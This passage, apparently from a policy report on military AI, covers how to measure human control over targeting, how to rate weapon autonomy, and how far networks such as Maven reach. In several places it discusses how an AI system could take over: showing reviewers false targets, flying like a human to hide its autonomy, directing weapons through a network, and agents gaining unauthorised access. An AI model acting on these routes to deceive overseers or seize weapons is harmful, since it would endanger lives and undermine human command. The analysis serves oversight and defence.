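Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that checks lasted only seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main fault lay with the rules that senior officers set, and reviewers who took longer might have approved many of the same strikes under those rules.

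Simple arithmetic helps test the claim that proper review was impossible. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so a team of twenty working eight-hour days could finish in a day and a half. At ten minutes per name, the same team would need about 39 days, which is slow in a war, but a larger team could do it faster. The team size is invented, and ten minutes might still be too short for a difficult case.

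What the officers checked for matters as much as how long they took. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes, and checking that each target was male would have caught only the women listed by mistake. A reviewer also could not correct bad data without other evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

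More senior officers may have had even less information. An investigation in the NZ Herald found that reports to senior leaders didn't indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or software. Leaders can't give AI-generated claims extra scrutiny unless they know which claims are AI-generated.

An analyst should record the 20 seconds as a claim by some officers about part of the war, not as a measured average. Investigators could use system logs with the time of each approval to see how quickly officers signed off, but they would still need to learn what work came before that.

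### Measuring effective control

Analysts with access to logs or exercises can use four measures to test whether a formal human role has any substance.

| Measure | What to collect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | Time from the target's appearance on screen to approval, including the fastest tenth of cases | An officer may have studied the target the day before, or left the window open during lunch |
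| Rate of human rejection | Rejected targets divided by proposed targets | A low rate fits both excellent software and blind trust |
| Targets per operator | Targets awaiting a decision divided by officers on duty, in the busiest period | Daily averages hide surges |
| Response to silence | What the system does in a test when nobody answers | Commanders may choose a different setting in wartime |

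The rate of rejection needs the most care. Suppose two units each review 1,000 proposed targets, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong targets rejected (of 100) | 90 | 10 |
| Right targets rejected (of 900) | 10 | 90 |
| Rate of rejection | 10% | 10% |

Unit A catches nine mistakes in ten, while Unit B's officers catch no more than they would by rejecting every tenth target without looking. Planting false targets in an exercise, like the false orders discussed earlier, would distinguish the two units, provided the officers don't know which day the test is.

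The number of targets per operator limits how long each target can be reviewed. The hypothetical brigade's 15 approvers work in three shifts of five and handle 100 targets a day, which leaves over an hour of officer time per target. But if 60 of those targets arrive within ten minutes, the five officers on duty have only 50 seconds of officer time for each. Review is most likely to fail during such surges, and a plotter could create one deliberately.

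A function's code in the inventory can depend on what the system does when nobody responds. If a weapon requests permission to fire and then fires after 30 seconds unless somebody objects, a person is on the loop, however the arrangement is described in the manual, because withholding approval does not stop the weapon from firing.

People can easily misunderstand such settings, as happened with a Patriot air defence battery. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot shot down a friendly Tornado jet. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, recounts that the US Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. Later a tactical director ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The change automatically triggered an engagement, and the Patriot hit another friendly aircraft. The two incidents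 killed three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn.

None of the four measures shows whether officers have any information that the software didn't supply. An officer could spend five minutes on each target, reject a tenth of them and still depend entirely on false images. Analysts should also record whether reviewers can look at raw sensor data or call someone who can see the target.

### Whether the law should require a minimum

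In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that have to react instantly would be exempt. Suppliers would also have to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before winning a contract.

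The group's case rests partly on how machine learning fails. Maven's image recognition had been trained on data from Afghanistan and was of little use over Ukraine until it received images from there. Software used in places its training data didn't cover can give wrong answers with high confidence, and a person might notice the error. The group also argues that without a legal minimum, supervision shrinks to approving whatever the machine proposes, and that a law would make the military justify each exception.

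The group chose five seconds because people reportedly can't form a basic picture of a situation in less than about three, and gain little from having more than about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested how quickly drivers of automated cars understood the road around them. Working out whether a man in a window is holding a rifle or hanging laundry may take much longer. The group itself says that at ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot incidents, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. It defends five seconds as a bare minimum that would work only with good training and well-designed screens.

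Critics of mandatory review can point out that five seconds is a long delay if the enemy's weapons fire without review. Jamming is a bigger obstacle, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator can't receive approval, and a strict rule would leave it useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that this is the strongest military reason for autonomy. Its waivers would let such drones keep fighting, but in a war with heavy jamming they could become routine.

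People also introduce errors. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment. Giving the crew more authority over the software wouldn't have prevented the shootdown.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger officer in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he gave the order to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have prevented this. He still wants people to make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what a stranger intends, though he accepts that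 autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His position suggests that any legal minimum for human decisions should vary with the setting.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject human control over each action as the standard. They argue that this standard assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them, and that it gives up military advantages. They propose that people command autonomous systems much as many Western armies command junior officers, by stating the purpose of an operation, setting limits and monitoring what happens.

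This is a poor safeguard against takeover because it relies on the AI system to keep to the purpose and the limits, and because a person who only states the purpose has fewer chances to refuse. It may well still be a sensible way to use reliable machines in combat.

A five-second pause wouldn't stop a deceptive system either, since it could show the officer a convincing false target. The rule would give some protection against takeover if it guaranteed that weapons don't fire without approval, because officers who suspected something could then stop an attack by doing nothing. It would be weakest in a crisis, when commanders would be most inclined to waive it. Notices to Congress would at least leave a record of waivers, and a yearly rise in their number would itself be an indicator.

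## Rating the autonomy of weapons in service

An inventory of functions shows how much one unit relies on people. To compare whole armed forces, or the same force ten years apart, an analyst also needs to rate the weapons. Hepworth and colleagues point out that no standard for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous is universally accepted. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiment with Kahn, complains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons". Three scales are in common use, but they measure different things and can rank the same weapons differently.

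### Ten levels for a single decision

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater robots, described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, give the shortened list that most later writers use. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---:|---|
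| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

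Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop, level 6 to a human on the loop, and level 10 to a human out of the loop. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to match to these categories because they describe what the computer reports, not whether anyone can stop it.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels to apply to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues think later researchers applied them far more broadly. A whole weapon has no single level. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the analyst defines its task narrowly enough. For example, a missile that needs a person to choose its target may still be at level 10 for adjusting its fins.

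The order of the levels is also doubtful. Software that narrows a list of targets to three is at level 3, well below software that acts and then reports, but it may have more power over the outcome if the officer has no other way to learn what the options were. An AI system trying to steer a military could have a lot of influence even at level 3.

Some researchers would drop such scales altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, question whether the scales predict anything useful. Shneiderman (2020) would keep the idea of levels but rate automation and human control separately, so that a system can score high on both. One example might be a gun that finds and tracks missiles by itself but stops as soon as a sailor turns a switch.

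### ALFUS and the whole mission

ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, rates a robot's performance over a whole mission on three axes: how complex the mission is, how difficult the environment is, and how independent the robot is of people. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes related guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reserves the term "fully autonomous" for a system that should complete its mission, within a set scope, with no help from people. A robot vacuum cleaner could meet that definition if the scope were one living room, so the rating also needs to account for the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment.

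Human independence is the easiest axis to put a number on. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, summarises a formula by another researcher, Meakin, that compares changes in the environment with the number of times a supervisor steps in:

independence = 10 × (changes − interventions) ÷ changes

If the environment changes 200 times during a flight and the supervisor steps in 10 times, the score is 9.5 out of 10. The score's weakness is that it counts every intervention equally. If the supervisor steps in only once, to choose the target, the score rises to 9.95, even though the drone would have attacked nothing without that choice.

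### The three categories in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on these weapons. It classifies them mainly by who selects the targets:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
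- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement.

Supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon, so the three categories are not successive levels of autonomy. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator" and that the new version drops "human". The change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. A weapon therefore doesn't become semi-autonomous just because another computer picks its targets.

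In the hardest cases, the rating depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets, so the swarm could change from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one during the mission.

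### Coding four weapons

An analyst can code a weapon on all three scales in four steps:

1. Fix the mode and the decision. The ratings below are for the choice of what to attack, in the mode that gives the weapon its usual purpose.
2. Find out what happens between detecting a target and attacking it, including what happens if nobody responds. This gives the Sheridan and Verplank level.
3. Rate mission complexity, environmental difficulty and human independence as low, medium or high. A finer ALFUS score would need test data that outsiders rarely have.
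4. Find out who selected the target and whether anyone can still stop the attack. This gives the category in the directive.

Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx shoot at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects incoming objects, and its computer identifies threats and fires at them. The crew can switch this mode on and off, but the gun fires without giving them time to veto the shot, so level 7 fits better than level 6. The mission is simple. The environment is of medium difficulty because the sea is fairly empty but friendly aircraft may be nearby. Human independence is high, but only for a few seconds at a time. The gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the directive exempts weapons that defend a crewed ship in this way from its review by senior officials.

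The crew of a Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, choose every target, which is level 1, or level 4 if software suggests one. The mission can be very complex, such as following a vehicle for hours and working out who is inside. Human independence is low, and the aircraft is semi-autonomous at most. The directive covers remotely operated armed aircraft but excludes munitions that the operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. The policy may therefore apply to the aircraft but not to the missiles it carries.

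Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. It homes in on radar signals. Its crew choose where to send it, and after launch it attacks a radar it detects there, even if nobody knew about that radar. This is level 10. The mission is simple, and the environment is relatively easy because a working radar's signals reveal its position. Human independence is high. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon without supervision.

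**A small drone with terminal target lock.** The operator of a weapon such as the American Switchblade 600 picks out a vehicle on the drone's video and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone through its final approach. The choice of target is at level 1, although the steering may be at level 10 if jamming cuts the link. The mission is simple, but the environment is hard because of smoke, camouflage and vehicles that look alike. Human independence is low before the lock and high after it. The drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

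| Weapon | Sheridan and Verplank level | ALFUS: mission / environment / independence | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Close-in gun | 7 | Low / medium / high | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | 1 to 4 | High / medium / low | Semi-autonomous at most |
| Anti-radar munition | 10 | Low / low / high | Autonomous |
| Drone with target lock | 1 | Low / high / low, then high | Semi-autonomous |

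These are judgments from general descriptions, and another analyst could reasonably move several of them by a step.

### Where the ratings disagree

The Harpy is the most autonomous of the four by level and by directive, but two of its three ALFUS ratings are low because it performs one easy task. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) dates its deployment to the late 1980s and describes its tracking as simple and predictable. The paper would reserve extra oversight for weapons that need machine learning to function and have some role in decisions about lethal force, which excludes the Harpy because it does not need machine learning.

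The directive's categories can also mislead readers about who can stop a weapon. Nobody can call back the "semi-autonomous" drone once jamming has cut its link, even though sailors can switch off the "autonomous" gun. An analyst who cares about people's power to refuse should add a separate column for whether a weapon can be stopped.

For assessing takeover risk, the biggest gap in all three scales is that they rate only what a weapon does after somebody has activated it. The remotely piloted aircraft scores lowest on autonomy, but it has no crew on board to refuse an order, and an AI system that controlled its data link could fly it. The close-in gun scores much higher but is mounted on a ship whose crew could refuse. A military could therefore own very few autonomous weapons and still be easy for an AI system to direct, if enough of its weapons take instructions over a network.

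*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes counting software as an autonomous weapon if it selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them, which would address part of this problem. Bondar and Mande have in mind systems like Ukraine's Delta, which combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors and helps commanders coordinate their drones. They expect such software eventually to make decisions all the way from detection to attack. If it did, a drone that only flew where the software sent it might look semi-autonomous by itself, but the drone and software together would select and engage targets without a person.

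The wider definition could cover almost anything. Bondar and Mande would include any software agent in the military whose actions can lead to destruction, which arguably includes a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Analysts can avoid this problem by rating the weapon and the software that directs it separately, then rating the two as a pair.

### How the definition changes the count

An analyst can count hundreds of autonomous weapons or none, depending on the definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes that the usual definition, which resembles the American one, includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, critics say it could even cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, though the US directive specifically excludes mines.

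Other governments have used much stricter definitions of autonomy. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* notes that the British Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems in 2011 as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon at the time could have met this description. Hepworth and colleagues write that China publicly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but with criteria that were technologically and logically implausible. A government with a strict enough definition can support a ban without giving up any of its weapons.

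Official denials should be read with the same care. In a 2026 Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official says that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A close-in gun in automatic mode seems to do that, but the statement could still be accurate if the official wouldn't call the gun's software AI. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the directive's senior review. The United States could still have had autonomous weapons, because defensive guns like the one above don't need the review.

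Tan interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no reports that the United States has deployed one. But he adds that the department hasn't said so directly, and that projects such as Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

### Modes, updates and real behaviour

Each rating applies to one mode of a weapon and one version of its software. The Department of Defense applies its approval rules for autonomous weapons to weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, even if their crews normally keep a person in charge.

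Analysts of takeover risk should likewise rate each weapon by its most autonomous mode, because an AI system or a human plotter wouldn't be bound by the usual setting. They should also record the mode crews normally use. If the two differ widely, a force could become much more autonomous overnight without buying anything.

Software updates are harder to detect than modes. Suppose an update to a target-lock drone makes it look for the nearest similar vehicle if it loses the one its operator chose. The drone looks the same in a photograph and keeps the same name in the budget, but it has gone from semi-autonomous to autonomous. The directive requires a new review when changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms take it well outside what officials reviewed, but outsiders may never hear of the new review. A database entry should therefore include the software version, if known, and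 the date someone last confirmed what the weapon does. The date matters because a three-year-old rating of a drone is unreliable in a war where both sides keep rewriting their software.

Pittman points out that a weapon's autonomy in operation can be higher or lower than the level in its design. Manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate autonomy when selling to generals and to play it down when talking to journalists.

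Turkey's Kargu-2 drone is the best-known disputed case. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones of this type had been used in Libya the year before and were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that software had chosen the target in any particular attack. A database needs separate fields for claimed capability and observed autonomy, because the report is good evidence of the first but weak evidence of the second.

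Even careful analysts can contradict themselves about how autonomous a weapon is. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Later in the same CSIS paper, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Someone building a database from the paper could list the V2U as autonomous or not, depending on which passage they used. A more useful database would record which tasks witnesses or investigators have confirmed that the drone performs without a communications link, such as navigating, recognising a target, choosing between targets and attacking. Investigators can sometimes confirm these by examining wreckage.

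### Inferring autonomy from behaviour

Analysts often have to judge how autonomous a weapon is only by watching it. Pittman proposes estimating its level of autonomy by comparing its actions with a human operator's.

The method needs a lookup table of human behaviour that lists, for example, the direction, speed, duration and angle of a turn. An observer records the system's actions in order as a string, with one symbol for each action. A computer then calculates the edit distance between this string and the string for human behaviour, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. This distance determines the system's rating on a five-level scale adapted from one for self-driving cars.

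Suppose a human pilot would climb, turn left, turn right and dive, but the drone climbs, turns right, turns left and dives. Two of the four steps differ, so if each replacement counts as one edit, the distance is 2. On Pittman's scale, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 mean at least level 2. He says "at least" because observers can't tell what else a system could have done.

Pittman presents this as a theoretical framework and reports no trial of it. Its serious flaw is that it treats unlike-human behaviour as a sign of autonomy. A clumsy novice with a remote control would get a high score, so the score isn't a reliable minimum estimate of autonomy. Software trained on recordings of expert pilots would get a low one. The published algorithm also ignores any action that isn't in the human table, so it discards manoeuvres that no human pilot would attempt, which might be the best evidence that a machine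 was in control. An AI system could therefore hide its independence just by flying like a person.

Jamming offers a simpler test. If a drone keeps correcting its course towards a moving truck after losing its radio link, software is probably steering it, though the observer would have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. The observer would still not know whether the operator or the software chose the truck. If drones that lost their links early in the flight repeatedly found and hit vehicles that their operators could not have seen beforehand, the software was probably choosing the targets.

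### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues propose inspecting a system's code instead of watching it run. They did this for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and take actions, and not for weapons. Their method scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
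| Environment | Limited access to the internet, memory and computing | Access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the agents' interactions |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. Eight had the highest score for actions, and seven had the highest score for human involvement, meaning at least some of their agents never consulted the user.

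The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.64 overall, which they consider substantial, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which a reviewer may miss. This is a problem for applying the method to weapons, because what a weapon can do is what an inspector would most need to rate correctly.

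Code can, however, show what a system does when nobody answers a request for input. AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Even an agent set to "always" can still carry on after a delay without an answer if its developer has added an automatic reply. A user may also chat with one agent while others work out of sight without requesting human input. Command software could have the same features, and an inspector who found them would learn more than from reading in a manual that humans must approve the system's actions.

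Inspecting code would be most useful for the software that assigns targets to drones. It would work less well for a drone's image recognition, which depends on a trained model rather than instructions a person can read. Cihon and colleagues leave the model out of their scoring and accept that code can't reveal behaviour that appears only in use. Access is a larger obstacle, because the ten applications they examined were open source, whereas a military would let few outsiders read its targeting code.

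### What a catalogue can count

A catalogue of weapons gives the analyst a list to rate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled one of 26 military AI systems from public information covering 2019 to 2024:

| Domain | Systems listed | Deployed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Command and control | 7 | 4 |
| Air | 9 | 6 |
| Land | 6 | 3 |
| Sea | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **26** | **14** |

Of the other twelve, nine had been demonstrated and three were in development. Russia and the United States each accounted for four of the deployed systems.

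The table gives 14 examples and is not a count of all such systems in the world. It contains no autonomy levels, and its entries have little in common. They include Lavender, the Israeli database from the reports on Gaza, and Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into tanks. Ukraine alone fields around 400 types of drone, according to CSIS, and anyone compiling a full catalogue would need to decide which of them count as separate systems.

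"Deployed" also means that the machine is in service, not necessarily that its AI is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write in their text that the Lancet "reportedly" has autonomous targeting and that Estonia's THeMIS ground vehicle "potentially" does, but their table omits these qualifiers. Analysts who reuse such a list should add a column for evidence that each autonomous function has worked in the field.

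The rows also differ enormously in scale, though each counts as one deployed system. One row covers the Geran-2, a Russian attack drone of the Iranian Shahed type. CSIS estimates that Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone. Another row covers Ghost Fleet, an American programme for uncrewed ships.

Using large numbers of drones doesn't imply much autonomy. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. But they say a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

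### Adding up the ratings

To rate a whole force, an analyst can calculate what share of its weapons falls into each category. The answer depends on how the weapons are weighted. This imaginary country owns only the four types coded above:

| Weapon | Number | Explosive carried by each (kg) | Total explosive (kg) | Category |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Close-in guns | 50 | 0 | 0 | Operator-supervised autonomous |
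| Remotely piloted aircraft | 100 | 300 | 30,000 | Semi-autonomous |
| Anti-radar munitions | 450 | 20 | 9,000 | Autonomous |
| Drones with target lock | 9,400 | 5 | 47,000 | Semi-autonomous |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **86,000** | |

By number, 95 percent of the weapons are semi-autonomous, 0.5 percent are autonomous with supervision and 4.5 percent are autonomous without it. Now suppose an update lets the small drones choose a new target when they lose the old one. The share of autonomous weapons, with or without supervision, changes as follows:

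| Weighting | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---:|---:|
| By type of weapon | 50% | 75% |
| By number of weapons | 5% | 99% |
| By weight of explosive | 10% | 65% |

A count by type is the easiest to make from a catalogue but the least informative, because it gives 50 guns the same weight as 9,400 drones. A count of individual weapons is better for tracking change over time, but cheap drones dominate the total. An analyst who isn't sure whether the country has installed the drones' software update can only give a range of 5 to 99 percent. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it shows that the drone software is the thing to investigate.

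Weighting by explosive is a crude way to measure destructive power. It gives the guns a weight of zero even though they can destroy missiles. It also ignores that an aircraft can come back for more bombs, while a loitering munition works only once. If each aircraft flew 30 full loads in a month, the aircraft could drop 900,000 kilograms, and the autonomous share before the update would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent. In a country with nuclear weapons, the warheads would outweigh everything else, and the figure would barely reflect the rest of the force.

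None of these weightings measures how useful a weapon would be for seizing a country. Most drones are poorly suited to a coup, so an analyst should report armed ground robots on a separate line. An increase from 10 ground robots to 200 would barely change a total that includes 10,000 other weapons, but it could matter more to a plotter than all the drones.

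## Measuring how many weapons and data systems one network can reach

Analysts need to measure network integration as well as autonomy. Network integration is the degree to which sensors, weapons and command systems share data and take directions from common software. A brigade of ordinary crewed tanks would score close to zero for autonomy, but if every tank commander relies on the same digital map, one false entry could send the whole brigade against friendly troops. A thousand Harpy drones with separate crews would all count as autonomous weapons, but nobody could send them all at one target without persuading every crew.

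Combining data systems can remove an accidental safeguard against false reports. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how American analysts used to consult several unconnected systems, sometimes reading printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, says people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. But when one system contained a false report, another might contradict it. If everyone looks at a single combined picture, they may have no other source that contradicts the error.

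### Four levels of access

For each weapon, an analyst can record the most that the network is able to do with it:

- reading data: software receives the weapon's position, video or fuel level
- recommending: software suggests a target or a plan to the people who operate the weapon
- tasking: software sends an order to move, watch or prepare
- commanding fire: a digital order makes the weapon fire, and nobody at the weapon has to agree

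A person at headquarters may have to approve the message at any of these levels. The levels describe how far a message could get if somebody forged that approval.

Suppose a country has 3,000 weapons:

| Weapons | Number | Highest level of access |
|---|---:|---|
| Loitering munitions that crews program before launch | 1,000 | None |
| Tanks that report their position | 300 | Reading data |
| Howitzers whose crews receive suggested targets | 400 | Recommending |
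| Attack drones that the network steers but a soldier must arm | 700 | Tasking |
| Attack drones that fire on a network order | 600 | Commanding fire |

The network can read data from 2,000 weapons (67 percent of the force), assign tasks to 1,300 (43 percent), and fire 600 (20 percent). An official could truthfully call two thirds of the force "connected", even though the network can fire only a fifth of it. The network can't reach any of the loitering munitions, which may be the most autonomous weapons in the country.

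The count also depends on how soldiers arm the 700 drones. If a soldier has to pull out a metal pin, a hacker cannot arm the drones remotely. If the soldier taps a button on a tablet instead, an intruder who controlled the software might be able to arm them too, which would raise the share that the network could fire from 20 to 43 percent. Analysts should therefore note whether each barrier is physical or only a software setting.

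Manuals and interface standards list the digital orders a weapon is supposed to accept. These lists can be misleading, because a "digital link" may be a soldier who reads coordinates from one screen and types them into another. A military command can get better evidence during an exercise by sending a test order to every weapon and counting how many respond.

### Users and connected systems

There is unusually good public data on the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the 18th Airborne Corps operated with twenty people. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number had since grown significantly.

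Maven seems to reach the tasking level. Its software labels possible targets in live video, then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike them. A user can compare how long each would take and order the strike from the same screen. CSIS's description does not specify whether that order goes to a crew, who could refuse it, or to the weapon itself.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Palantir, which builds Maven, claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from 20,000, that rate would give:

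20,000 × 2^(8/6) ≈ 50,000 in January 2026

20,000 × 2^(16/6) ≈ 127,000 in September 2026

The official figures match the claim up to January, but since then they match it only if "over 100,000" means well over 100,000. The department has roughly three million troops and civilian staff, so perhaps 3 or 4 percent of them use Maven.

A licence is weaker evidence than actual use. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that a new licence lets every Marine command, including the reserves, use Maven on any network its people are authorised to use. Before 1 October 2026, only certain commands had access, and only through the military's network for secret information. The Marine Corps counted 5,500 users in the month before an August training summit, when it had roughly 170,000 Marines on active duty. Counting everyone eligible would have overstated use about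 thirtyfold, though use has probably grown since.

Active users also differ in how much they could affect. Marines now file routine situation reports through Maven, and many users may use it for little else. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The officers who approved those strikes were presumably a small fraction of the 100,000 active users. An analyst should break the total down by role and level of access, but still count people who only file reports, because those reports contribute to what commanders see.

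Some of the users are now software. On 25 June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the department is working with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The department says Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself, which would place it at the recommending level.

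Agents that only make recommendations can still have a lot of influence, and the department's claim may be hard to verify. A defence official who works on intelligence security, but not on Agent Network, told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China* reports more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools. Many of those probably do office work, and the total alone doesn't show which systems they can reach.

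An analyst would want a list of the systems each agent can read and the systems it can change. In 2026, AI agents gained access to outside systems without authorisation, so formal access understates the access they might get.

### How much depends on one company

An analyst can measure dependence on a supplier by calculating the share of units that use the largest supplier's software. That share varies with which layer of software the analyst counts, as it does in the US Army's new battlefield network.

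The Army calls the network Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes four layers:

- the applications that soldiers use
- a common source of data for those applications
- the computers and cloud services that store the data
- the radios and satellite links that carry it

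In October 2026 the Army's suppliers of command and control software looked fairly diverse at the top layer. Ceder (2026) reports that nine companies would share $93.6 million to build applications (*US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

The data layer is more concentrated. According to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), the Army awarded Anduril $162.8 million on 30 September to continue work on the layer and begin introducing it across I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific. Options could raise the contract to $1.8 billion over five years. Palantir and two smaller companies have helped build the layer, but Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, describes Anduril's Lattice software as underpinning the whole network. A false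 entry in the common data could appear in all nine companies' applications.

GAO reports that the Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The Army chose one division to test Anduril's prototype and another to test a second prototype, so Anduril's share is now about one division in 11. If the Army adopts Anduril's version everywhere, that share could approach all 11 divisions at the data layer, even as the number of companies writing applications keeps growing.

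Contract values are a poor substitute for counting the weapons and data systems a network can reach. In March 2026 the Army combined more than 120 procurement actions for Anduril's products into one contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The U.S. Army (2026) describes that sum as a maximum, not committed money. The first order, for software to counter drones, was worth $87 million, less than half of one percent of the maximum.

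The same caution applies to the value of Palantir's contracts. *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025) puts the company's Maven contract at nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029. A separate 2025 Army agreement could be worth up to $10 billion over a decade, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). Contract records can show how much the government has actually ordered, but an analyst would still need to find out which units use the software and for what.

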